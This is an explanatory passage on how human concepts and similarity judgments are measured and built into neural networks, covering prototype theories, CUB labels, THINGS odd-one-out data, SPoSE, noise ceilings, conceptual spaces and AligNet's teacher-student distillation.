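# Building human concepts into learning systems and measuring how well they are captured

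## Concepts, categories and what a network represents

People sort things into categories, and they reason about a new thing from the category they think it belongs to. Someone who recognises an unfamiliar animal in a hedge as a bird expects it to fly off and would not be surprised to find a nest nearby. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science want neural networks to organise the world in a similar way, and to measure how close a given network comes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. The usual procedure does not require the network to learn the categories people use.

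A *concept* is a mental or machine capacity to treat things as being of one kind and to reason about them accordingly. A *category* is the set of things a concept applies to. The concept BIRD (philosophers write concepts in capitals) lets a person recognise a robin and expect it to lay eggs, while the category contains every robin and every penguin, including those nobody has ever seen. One word can serve two concepts. "Bat" can mean a toy or an animal, and Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, meant the toy when they asked students how good an example of a toy a "bat" is. A concept can also lack a ready word in English. *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk, describes the Korean *jeong*, a feeling somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and grows only with time.

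Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main candidates: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as the meanings of words. Defining a concept as a capacity follows the abilities view, which has the advantage that researchers can test for an ability in both people and machines. Critics object that this view explains little about mental processes. The same objection applies to machines, since researchers can know that a network tells birds from other animals without knowing how it does so.

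### Four accounts of concepts

On the definitional account, a concept consists of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. As the philosophers Margolis and Laurence describe it, a person decides whether something is a bird by breaking BIRD into its constituents and checking each one against the object. If the constituents are "animal" and "has feathers", a robin and a penguin both pass, a bat fails, and no bird is more of a bird than another. The account also explains learning, since a person can acquire a concept by assembling its constituents. But philosophers have produced hardly any definitions that other philosophers accept, and people do treat some members of a category as better examples than others.

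The prototype account starts from that last fact. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked people to list the attributes of category members and found that the members people consider typical tend to share the most attributes with the rest. A prototype is a summary of such attributes, and a thing falls under the concept if it matches enough of them. A robin matches nearly all the attributes of birds, and a penguin matches fewer. A bat also has wings and flies, so the summary must give feathers and beaks enough weight to exclude it.

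Typicality is easy to measure. Uyeda and Mandler had 50 students rate items from 1 (a very good example of the category) to 7 (a very poor one), and robin averaged 2.16, chicken 4.32 and vulture 4.74. Penguin was not on their list, but the textbook chapter *The Elements of Cognition*, from Thompson Rivers University, places it with the ostrich among the very atypical birds. Uyeda and Mandler's ratings matched Rosch's earlier ones more closely for some categories than for others, with a correlation of 0.94 for clothing and 0.71 for birds. This was an early sign that people may vary in ways an average doesn't show.

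Exemplar theorists propose that a person stores memories of particular birds, rather than a summary, and compares a new animal with those memories. A robin resembles many of them. A penguin resembles mainly other penguins, but that is enough for anyone who has seen a few to recognize it as a bird. A bat resembles remembered bats more than remembered birds.

Comparisons like these work best for quick judgments. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. The theory account, usually called the "theory theory", explains this answer by placing each concept in a web of beliefs, in this case about animals' ancestry and insides. On this account, a penguin is a bird because of what it descends from and how its body works. But beliefs differ from person to person, so the account makes it unclear whether two people ever share a concept.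 The same dispute is stronger over whether people and machines can share one.

The prototype and theory accounts of concepts can be compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal that a single concept includes both a prototype, which people use to sort things quickly, and a theory, which they use for more careful inference. If that is right, a machine could match one part of a human concept but not the other.

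### How a network turns an input into a vector

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches a network as 150,528 numbers, three brightness values for each pixel. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds the products up in many different combinations, and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, a basic layer computes

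$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the input, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets that training has set, and $h$ is the resulting list of numbers. The next layer takes $h$ as its input, and so on to the last, which produces an answer such as a probability for each label. Text goes through similar steps once the program has replaced each word or piece of a word with a list of numbers.

The list $h$ is an *activation vector*, which researchers usually call the network's *representation* of an input at that layer. The activations change with each photograph, while the weights stay the same.

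Since every input to a layer becomes a vector with the same number of entries, one can measure the distance between any two inputs. As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two units and turns a robin into (4, 3), a penguin into (1, 3) and a bat into (4, 1). The straight-line distance from the robin is 2 to the bat and 3 to the penguin, so the bat is nearer. If the second number in every vector is doubled, the distance to the bat becomes 4 while the distance to the penguin stays 3, so the penguin is now nearer. A later layer can stretch the vectors in this way. Researchers also often compare the angle between two vectors and ignore their lengths, which can give a different order. A distance therefore measures how differently the network responds to two inputs at one layer, according to one chosen measure. Treating that distance as psychological similarity requires a further assumption.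 The idea of representing similarity as distance is older than these networks and appears, for example, in the theory of conceptual spaces.

Training needs a *loss*, a number that is high when the network's output is bad. The usual loss for labelled photographs is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If it gave "bird" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.1 it is about 2.3. The training procedure works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with further examples. Because this loss depends only on the labels and the final probabilities, it is the same whether the penguin's vector lies near the robin's or near the bat's, as long as those probabilities are the same.

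*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a network from its existing weights, usually on a smaller dataset and often with a different loss. It is one way of building in human structure, which means deliberately giving a learning system such structure through its data, training objective, architecture or starting weights. Training on human feedback does not necessarily build in such structure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept Alignment* that this method acts on behaviour, and that nobody knew exactly how the changes affected the model's concepts or whether they made those concepts more human.

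### Sorting, relating and inferring

A claim that a network has captured a human concept may mean that the network puts the same items into the category as people do. It may mean that the network relates concepts as people do, placing robin closer to sparrow than to penguin and BIRD under ANIMAL. Or it may mean that the network uses the category to make inferences, as people do. In an example from Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*, a person who learns that one projector contains a halogen bulb expects other projectors to contain one too.

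A system can label examples correctly and still get the similarities between them, and the inferences they support, wrong. Rane and colleagues cite a classifier, from 2016 work on explaining classifiers' predictions, that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the animals. A system that used only this rule would agree with a person on every label if it were tested on photographs in which wolves, and only wolves, stand in snow. But it would place a wolf in snow close to an empty snowfield and far from the same wolf on grass. A person who hears that wolves carry a parasite will also be wary of a wolf on grass, and perhaps of the neighbour's dog, while a snow detector supports neither conclusion. Testing the system on more photographs of the same kind would not expose these faults, because it would still label every photograph correctly.

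Matching relations is stronger evidence than matching labels, but it is still not conclusive. In some language models, the vector for "man" is related to the vector for "king" roughly as "woman" is to "queen". Rane and colleagues treat such patterns as clues to human-like structure but warn that they do not guarantee human-like use.

### Why a mismatch matters

Two parties can want the same thing and still disagree because they understand the situation through different concepts. A young child and an adult may both want to share juice equally. But if the child watches the adult pour equal amounts into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, the child will believe that the tall glass holds more, so they will disagree about whether the shares are equal.

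Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, worked out a version of this problem for an observer that infers a person's goals from behaviour; Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) is the peer-reviewed version under the same title. The setting is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function $R$, which scores actions, and learns a policy, a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. What the policy can achieve depends on a transition function $T$, which gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another. The inverse problem runs the other way. The observer sees a trajectory $\zeta$, a sequence of states and actions, and works out which rewards would make it likely:

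$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(R)\prod_t \pi_{(R,T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_{(R,T)}$ is the policy of someone who plans well, or nearly so, for reward $R$ in a world that works according to $T$. The standard method assumes the person plans with the true $T$.

People often plan with something simpler. Rane and colleagues use the term *construal* for the simplified picture of a situation that a person acts on, and write it as a different transition function $\tilde T$. Their opening example is a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian has the lane in mind, and knows what happens in it, must conclude that he wants a bicycle to hit him. The remedy is to infer the reward and the construal together:

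$$P(R,\tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(R,\tilde T)\prod_t \pi_{(R,\tilde T)}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

How much can go wrong without this? The 2023 paper borrows a bound on the gap in performance, on the true task, between a learner that models the construal and one that does not:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

The factor $\gamma$, below 1, sets how much future rewards count. Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk grows rapidly with $\gamma$, with the size of the rewards and with the mismatch between the two pictures. But an upper limit only allows for a large gap and doesn't show that one occurs. If a walker mistakes an open passage for a wall, $T$ and $\tilde T$ disagree completely about one move and the last term equals 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is then 180 times the largest reward, although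 no two policies in such a task can differ by more than 20 times that reward, so for mistakes of this kind the argument has to rest on the simulation.

The simulation is based on a story in which Alice wants coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but she goes to the fast-food place because the only way into the bakery's closed courtyard is through a building that she does not realise is unlocked. The researchers turned this into grid mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and three-by-three blocks, some of which contain light-blue squares, or "notches", that a walker can pass through. They simulated walkers who preferred pink or yellow and who did or did not understand notches, each in three mazes.

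The revealing case is a walker who prefers pink and does not understand notches. She walks to pink in the one maze where an ordinary route leads there, and settles for yellow in the other two. The standard method counts two visits to yellow against one to pink and confidently infers that she prefers yellow. The joint method gets her preference right, because "prefers pink, misses the notches" fits all three walks and "prefers yellow" fits only two. Without the walk to pink, she would have behaved just like a walker who prefers yellow, and the observer could have told the two apart only by its prior beliefs. For the walkers who understood notches, the two methods did equally well.

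The researchers then showed replays of the same walks to 100 people, telling them that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their preferred colour if it seemed accessible. Participants judged whether each walker realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. Even with these instructions, only 70% got the revealing walker's preference right, compared with 98% or 99% for each of the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and at 0.76 with the standard one, but with only four scenarios, these correlations are weak evidence of how closely either method resembles human reasoning. The experiment shows that most people can take another person's construal into account once someone has pointed out the possibility, but it did not test whether they do so unprompted.

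The word "concept" is also used loosely here. A walker who overlooks a notch may understand passages and simply not have looked. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) explores this possibility, using behaviour in a small grid task and a driving simulator to infer what a decision-maker tends to ignore. For the observer, inattention and a missing concept cause the same kind of error. The everyday cases in the 2023 paper mix the two. For example, a person who has not heard of a benefit does not apply for it, and a system that reads this as lack of interest misjudges what the person wants.

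"Prerequisite" may be too strong, since the successful method infers concepts and values together. But the method can succeed only if the right construal is among those it considers. In the mazes, the researchers supplied that construal by hand, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. An observer with no counterpart to the human concept of a bike lane could not consider that the pedestrian might have failed to notice one.

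## Ways of writing down human conceptual structure

The maze researchers could write the missing concept down by hand because it concerned a single kind of square. For a concept like BIRD, researchers have to collect answers from people and organize them into a *target structure* before they can use them to train a network or compare them with one. The target structure may be a table of attributes, a set of similarity judgments, a tree of categories or a geometric space. The choice matters because a network can only learn or match what the structure records.

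### Attribute labels

Psychologists have long asked people to list the properties of things. In 2005, McRae and colleagues collected 2,526 features for 541 objects this way. For a hammer, these might include being a tool and being heavy. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), Zheng, Baker and colleagues point out several weaknesses of such lists. The lists record each feature only as present or absent, without degrees. People leave out many features that most things share. They also mention only a little of what they know when they have no situation in mind, so hardly anyone will say that a tomato can be thrown.

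Machine-learning researchers usually give people a fixed checklist. The standard example is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the bird has black wings. One online worker went through the list for each photograph and gave every answer a certainty code. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) lists the codes as 1 (not visible), 2 (guessing), 3 (probably) and 4 (definitely). Each photograph becomes a row of 312 zeros and ones, and the table holds about 3.7 million answers.

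This format's great advantage is that every column has a name, so a person can check an entry by looking at the bird's wings. This made CUB the usual test for concept bottleneck models, which predict human-named concepts and then use those concepts to predict their answer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on such models and found that 72 used CUB. They nevertheless class its labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective. Better datasets are scarce because labelling costs grow in proportion to the number of concepts.

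Some of the noise comes from the vocabulary. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that the workers were not bird experts, and that one might call a belly red while another calls it rufous, a reddish brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow gets that label. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. The vote removes many labelling errors, but it also erases differences between males and females and between young and adult birds. It also discards the certainty codes, so the new label no longer records whether anyone could see the wings.

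*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels matched the workers' original answers on about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose only to 84% when the comparison was limited to answers marked "definitely", a little over half of the total, so the workers' doubts explain little of the mismatch. In nearly two thirds of the conflicts, the worker had marked an attribute as present that was absent in the species label. The species labels also make a shortcut possible, because a network that recognises a crow can output all 112 labels without detecting each attribute in the image.

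Saralajew and colleagues also used classifiers to predict the species from the original answers for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the attributes carry information, but popular concept-based models reportedly exceed 70%. The researchers don't treat 37.5% as a strict limit, since the answers contain errors and a photograph can show degrees that a yes or no leaves out. Still, the recorded attributes alone don't explain a high score on CUB.

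### Similarity judgments

Similarity judgments don't require anyone to decide beforehand which properties count. In the simplest version, people rate how alike two things are on a numerical scale. The number of pairs to rate grows quickly, because $n$ items form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A robin, a penguin and a bat form 3 pairs, while 1,854 objects form 1,717,731.

Another way is to have people move items around on a surface until the distances match how different the items seem. Moullec and Douven (2024) describe this spatial arrangement method in *Cheaper Spaces*. It is fast because placing one item sets its distance from all the others. But at most three items can be equally far from one another on a flat surface, so a person who finds four items equally different cannot show it.

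Odd-one-out judgments require less of people, who see three items and pick the one least like the other two. This amounts to picking the most similar pair. The best-known collection uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object that have names in American English. Most are at what psychologists call the basic level, that of "dog" rather than "animal" or "poodle". *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people, after the researchers excluded about 15% of the responses for signs of careless answering. Participants saw three photographs without captions and were told to attend to the object, but not what should make one the odd one out. The median answer took under three seconds.

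The 1,854 objects allow 1.06 billion triplets, so the judgments cover less than 0.5% of them. The researchers chose the triplets so that every pair of objects appeared together at least once, and eight times on average. This sample can be enough if people compare objects along far fewer than 1,854 dimensions, because each judgment then also gives information about triplets nobody saw.

The third object supplies a context. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, people may pair the milk with the wine instead, since both are drinks. When the other two objects are a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

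Similarity data record many comparisons but not the reasons for them. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, observe that a dog could be closer to a cow than to a car because both are alive, or because of their size or shape. One response is to ask about a single aspect at a time. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) does this, with five people judging each triplet. Large collections usually show each trial to only one person. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) mentions this as a limitation of such datasets, including THINGS, because one answer doesn't show whether other people would have agreed.

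### From choices to dimensions

Since people disagree about the odd one out, the usual model gives each answer a probability. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity of objects $i$ and $j$. The probability that a person judges $i$ and $j$ the most alike of the three pairs is

$$P(i,j \mid i,j,k)=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Suppose the similarity is 2 for robin and penguin, 1 for robin and bat, and 0 for penguin and bat. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the three pairs have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The bat is the odd one out in two thirds of the answers, the penguin in about a quarter and the robin in the rest. Adding the same amount to all three similarities would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the similarities.

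The 0.67 could mean that two thirds of people always pair the robin with the penguin, or that everyone does so two thirds of the time. Zheng and colleagues pooled many people's answers and did not try to separate the two possibilities.

Nobody knows the similarities in advance, so Zheng and colleagues estimate them from the choices with a method they call *sparse positive similarity embedding*, or SPoSE. It gives each object a vector whose entries are all zero or positive, and computes the similarity of two objects as the dot product of their vectors:

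$$S_{ij}=\sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

Here $x_{if}$ is the value of object $i$ on dimension $f$. In an invented example with two dimensions, "bird-like" and "flying", the robin is (2, 1), the penguin (1, 0) and the bat (0, 1). The similarity is then $2\times1+1\times0=2$ for the robin and the penguin, 1 for the robin and the bat, and 0 for the penguin and the bat, which are the values used above. Unlike the similarities alone, the vectors also show why two objects are similar. The robin and the penguin are both bird-like, and the robin and the bat both fly.

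The procedure starts with 90 random values for every object and adjusts them to lower the loss

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log P(\text{pair chosen in trial } t)+\lambda\sum_{i,f}x_{if}$$

The first term is large when the model gave a low probability to the pair that a person chose. The second penalizes every non-zero entry, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researchers set by testing on judgments held back from training. An entry stays non-zero only if it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. Some whole dimensions shrink towards zero, and the researchers delete them.

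The two restrictions make the dimensions readable. Rotating all the vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, so without restrictions a "bird-like" dimension would fit the choices no better than some mixture of "bird-like" and "flying". Most rotations would produce negative entries, which SPoSE forbids, or spread each object's values over more dimensions, which it penalizes. Because a dimension can only add similarity, a researcher can look at the objects with the highest values and ask what they share.

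Zheng and colleagues obtained 49 dimensions from the first 1.45 million judgments, and a typical object used 14 of them. Hebart and colleagues obtained 66 from the full THINGS data. Some dimensions had split as the data grew, with one for plants and greenness becoming two. One of the researchers named all 66 by inspection, the least objective step in the procedure, although participants had mostly agreed with his names for the earlier 49. The same approach works for materials. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive", from 1.8 million judgments of photographs.

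The vectors also predict data that SPoSE was not trained on. Zheng and colleagues used them to sort objects into 23 categories with 85% accuracy and found a median correlation of 0.55 with typicality ratings. This is decent evidence that the dimensions reflect more than habits in one online task.

The number of dimensions is much less certain. Zheng and colleagues reran their procedure from different random starts, and on average about 39 dimensions matched closely between any two runs. Mahner and colleagues, using another method that also requires non-negative values, fitted the THINGS judgments with 35 dimensions and predicted choices almost as well as with the 66 (63.97% against 64.12%). These results don't show that people have exactly 66 dimensions in their heads. A network that matched the human similarities along different dimensions would predict the same choices.

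### The noise ceiling

An accuracy of 64% is better than it sounds, because people don't always agree with each other. The *noise ceiling* is the best score a model can be expected to reach given that disagreement. To estimate it for odd-one-out judgments, researchers show the same triplets to many people, find the share who gave the most common answer to each, and average these shares. If ten people judge three triplets and the most common answers get 10, 7 and 4 votes, the ceiling is 70%.

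A model that gives everyone the same answer does best by always giving the most common one, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy. In the example with the robin, the penguin and the bat, a model with the exact similarities would be right 67% of the time. Zheng and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 67.3% for THINGS, and their model reached 63.7%. For the full dataset, Hebart and colleagues found ceilings of 67.67% and 68.74% with two new sets of triplets, and their model reached 64.13%. Since guessing gives 33.3%, their model closes nearly nine tenths of the gap between chance and the ceiling.

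The estimate is slightly too high, because it uses the most common answer in the sample, which may not be the most common answer in the population. The bias is large in small samples. If three people guess at random, the most common answer gets 63% of the votes on average, though no model could predict more than a third of them. The THINGS researchers collected 25 or 40 answers per triplet before exclusions, which keeps the bias small.

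This ceiling applies to a model of people in general. When Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplet twice, those participants repeated their choice 86% of the time. That figure is an upper bound, since only 16 to 20 other triplets separated the repeats and people may have remembered their answers. Still, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of what looks like noise is stable differences between individuals, which a model could predict if its input identified who was answering.

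A ceiling also applies only to one way of scoring. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) gives a ceiling of 66.67% for THINGS. On the paper's own dataset, networks trained with AligNet, its method for teaching networks human similarity judgments, reached up to 68.6% on comparisons between broadly different categories, where agreement between people was only 61.9%. The networks could exceed that figure because they were scored against the majority answer, which is easier to predict than one person's choice. The meaning of a claim that a model is "at human level" on such a task therefore depends on whether the model was scored against the majority answer or individual choices.

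### Taxonomies

A taxonomy records which categories fall under which. The most widely used one is WordNet, a hand-built database of English that groups words with the same meaning into *synsets* and links each synset to broader and narrower ones. The synset for "robin" lies below the one for "bird", which lies below "animal". Because synsets stand for meanings, the two senses of "bat" have separate places. (Grammars are hand-written structures too, but they describe how words combine, and they belong with language learners.)

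A taxonomy best preserves inference from the general to the particular. Whatever is true of all animals is true of robins, and a program can infer this by following the links. Researchers also use the links to match datasets that name things at different levels. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) uses them to apply human similarity data for one set of image categories to another, the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset. It assigns each class the synsets below it in WordNet, which works for 68 of the 100. When a synset falls under several classes, it goes to the most specific one, and exact ties are dropped.

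A pure hierarchy cannot represent degrees of category membership. In it, a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, so it omits the differences in typicality that Rosch and Mervis studied. It also omits the groupings that people easily make up for a particular occasion, such as things one could throw at a bad actor.

Zheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of what is lost as a result. They took vectors that other researchers had built from word statistics and WordNet's links, and used them to predict the odd-one-out choices. The better version of these vectors was right 49% of the time, against 64% for SPoSE. Yet the two did equally well, at 85%, when the task was to sort objects into 23 categories. The comparison is imperfect because the vectors had 300 dimensions to SPoSE's 49 and came partly from text. But it is consistent with the idea that an object's category only partly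 predicts what people will find similar to it.

### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed *conceptual spaces*, a format that combines similarity with categories. The *quality dimensions* of a space are ways things can differ, such as pitch and loudness for sounds. Each object is a point, the distance between two points represents how dissimilar the objects are, and a concept is a region of the space.

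Gärdenfors adds that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If two shades are red, every shade between them should be red too. This rules out many possible concepts, such as one that covers red and green but nothing in between. It would also help explain how people learn a concept from a few examples, since a learner who has seen two members can infer that everything between them is also a member.

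Prototypes produce such regions automatically. Place the prototype of each concept in the space and assign every point to the nearest one, which gives what mathematicians call a Voronoi tessellation. A point $x$ is at least as close to prototype $p$ as to prototype $q$ if

$$\lVert x-p\rVert^2\le\lVert x-q\rVert^2$$

Multiplying out and cancelling $\lVert x\rVert^2$ gives

$$2x\cdot(q-p)\le\lVert q\rVert^2-\lVert p\rVert^2$$

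The left side is linear in $x$, so the points that satisfy the condition all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the prototypes. If two points lie on that side, so does every point between them. The region for $p$ is where the conditions for all rival prototypes hold at once, and an overlap of convex regions is convex. A penguin can be far from the bird prototype and still be a bird, as long as every other prototype is farther away. The argument requires straight-line distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each dimension, the regions may not be convex.

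Colour is the best test case for convexity, because researchers can measure it and have spaces, such as CIELAB, whose distances roughly follow perceived differences. For the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages named 330 colour chips. The linguist Gerhard Jäger analysed these data in 2010 and concluded that colour terms across the languages correspond to convex regions of CIELAB. He first filtered out much of the variation in naming as noise, so the finding concerns the shared pattern more than any one speaker's use of a word. It supports convexity but doesn't show that prototypes cause it, since other ways of dividing a space also yield convex regions.

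It is harder to say what would count as a test of convexity for BIRD, because whether a region is convex depends on the dimensions. Bending the space can make a convex region non-convex or the reverse. Even simple stretching, which preserves convexity, can change which prototype is nearest, as it changed the robin's nearest neighbour in the earlier example. There are independent reasons to prefer certain dimensions for colour, but for animals or furniture researchers usually have to infer the dimensions from people's judgments, and with enough freedom in that step they could make almost any category convex.

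Researchers usually infer the positions of items in a similarity space by collecting similarity ratings and applying *multidimensional scaling*, which looks for positions whose distances match the ratings as closely as possible. Moullec and Douven argue that this is slow and costly, and that the resulting space often can't accommodate items outside the original set. They tested ready-made vectors for word meanings as a substitute and found that some approximate human similarity judgments quickly and cheaply. These vectors may be good enough for a psychologist who needs a rough estimate, but they are riskier as a standard for judging machines, because a network trained on similar text could match them, errors included, without being any closer to human judgments.

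## Training networks on human similarity judgments

Researchers can use similarity judgments to change a network as well as to describe people. The simplest method leaves the network as it is and changes only how one computes similarity from its representations. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, found that the raw representations of image networks already predicted people's similarity ratings reasonably well. They improved the fit by giving each feature a weight:

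$$S=FWF^\top,\qquad S_{ij}=\sum_k w_k f_{ik}f_{jk}$$

The matrix $F$ has a row for each image and a column for each feature of the network, and $W$ holds one weight per feature. The network supplies $F$, so the researchers learned only the weights, choosing them to minimize the squared difference between $S$ and the human ratings. In the earlier two-unit example, the robin was (4, 3), the penguin (1, 3) and the bat (4, 1). With both weights set to 1, the dot product is 19 for the robin and the bat and 13 for the robin and the penguin. Tripling the second weight raises these to 25 and 31, so the robin becomes more similar to the penguin than to the bat.

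Weights can only strengthen or weaken existing features, whereas a full linear transform can also combine them into new ones, because each number in the new vector can depend on every number in the old one. But a transform could also shrink the differences between dogs without losing any accuracy on the human judgments, because THINGS has one photograph for each kind of object, so no triplet compares two dogs. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed *gLocal*, a transform that fits the judgments while largely preserving each image's nearest neighbours. The transformed representations agreed well with people and were better than the originals for learning from a few examples.

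### How AligNet works

A linear transform can only rearrange what the final representation already contains. Fine-tuning the network itself allows deeper changes, but 1,854 photographs are few for that. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain that powerful networks immediately overfit on them, fitting these particular photographs instead of the pattern behind the judgments, and forget many of their earlier skills. Their team's method, AligNet (Muttenthaler et al., *Nature*, November 2025), avoids this by using the human judgments to adjust one network, the *teacher*. The teacher then labels millions of new triplets, and the researchers fine-tune other networks, the *students*, on those labels.

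The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which had learned from millions of images paired with text and turns each image into a vector $x$ of 1,152 numbers. The researchers kept its weights fixed and learned an *affine transform*, a linear transform plus a constant shift:

$$x'=Wx+b$$

The dot products of the transformed vectors give three similarities for each triplet, and the choice rule used for SPoSE turns these into three probabilities, $q$.

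The transform also needs target probabilities. A single answer in THINGS records a choice but not how doubtful it was, so the researchers first fitted the judgments with VICE, a method that gives each object a mean and a variance on every dimension. They drew 50 sets of vectors from this model and averaged the choice probabilities to obtain a target $p^*$. For the robin, the penguin and the bat, one person's answer might say only that the robin and the penguin go together. The target could instead be 0.67 for that pair, 0.24 for the robin and the bat, and 0.09 for the penguin and the bat. Training then solves

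$$\min_{W,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{3}p^*_{sk}\log\frac{p^*_{sk}}{q_{sk}}+\lambda\lVert W-\bar w I\rVert_F^2$$

where $s$ runs over triplets, $k$ over the three pairs in each, and $\bar w$ is the average of the diagonal entries of $W$. The first term is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The second pulls $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, which would stretch every vector equally and leave the neighbours unchanged. The transform raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.67%.

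The researchers then created new triplets from the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. They computed the teacher's transformed vector for each image and sorted the vectors into 500 clusters with *k-means*, a procedure that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of 500 centres and adjusts the centres until they stop moving. Each triplet has two images from one cluster and one from another. The researchers sampled 10 million triplets and found that using more brought no further benefit.

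The teacher then gives each triplet a *soft label*, which is a probability for each of the three pairs. Unlike a single choice, a soft label distinguishes an obvious odd one out from a near tie.

Finally, the researchers *distil* the labels into a student, which means training the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If $p$ now stands for the teacher's probabilities and $S^\dagger$ for the student's similarities, the objective is

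$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1B\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3}p_{sk}\log\frac{p_{sk}}{q_{sk}}+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2,\qquad q_{sk}=\frac{e^{S^\dagger_{sk}/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}e^{S^\dagger_{sl}/\tau}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of triplets in a training batch, $\theta$ stands for all the student's weights, and $\theta_0$ for their values before fine-tuning. The last term discourages the student from moving far from those values, and so from forgetting what it knew. The researchers set the *temperature* $\tau$ to 100, so a difference of 100 between two of the student's similarities counts as much as a difference of 1 between the teacher's. (The equation in *Nature* has a stray minus sign, which would train students to disagree with the teacher. The preprint's version is correct.)

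Suppose the teacher again assigns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to the three pairs formed from the robin, the penguin and the bat. A student that assigns a third to each pair has a divergence of about 0.27. A student that assigns 0.98 to the robin-penguin pair and 0.01 to each of the other two has a divergence of about 0.7, although it picks the same odd one out as the teacher. The objective therefore penalizes unwarranted confidence as well as wrong choices.

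### How far the students agree with people

The students were *vision transformers*, a common type of image network, that had already been trained in different ways. Some had learned to predict ImageNet labels. DINOv1 and DINOv2 had learned from images without labels, CapPa had learned to write captions, and a smaller SigLIP had learned from images and text, as the teacher had. Before AligNet, their scores on THINGS ranged from 34.8%, barely above guessing, to 51.2%. AligNet raised them all to between 59.4% and 62.5%.

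Most people who see a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish as the odd one out, but Lampinen and Greff report that most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture. In one student, fine-tuning moved the vectors for lizards from near those for some plants and fruits to near those for other animals. More generally, it moved the vectors for images from the same basic-level category closer together and those for images from different broad categories apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that this hierarchy appeared although nobody explicitly trained the students on one. It did have indirect sources, since the clusters had already grouped the images and the teacher had learned from text that often names categories.

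THINGS is a weak test of AligNet because the teacher learned from judgments of the same objects. The researchers therefore collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet, and called the dataset *Levels*. Coarse-grained triplets show three broadly different things, fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. ImageNet has many classes of dogs and birds, so the researchers grouped its classes into 717 broader ones before sampling to keep these animals from dominating.

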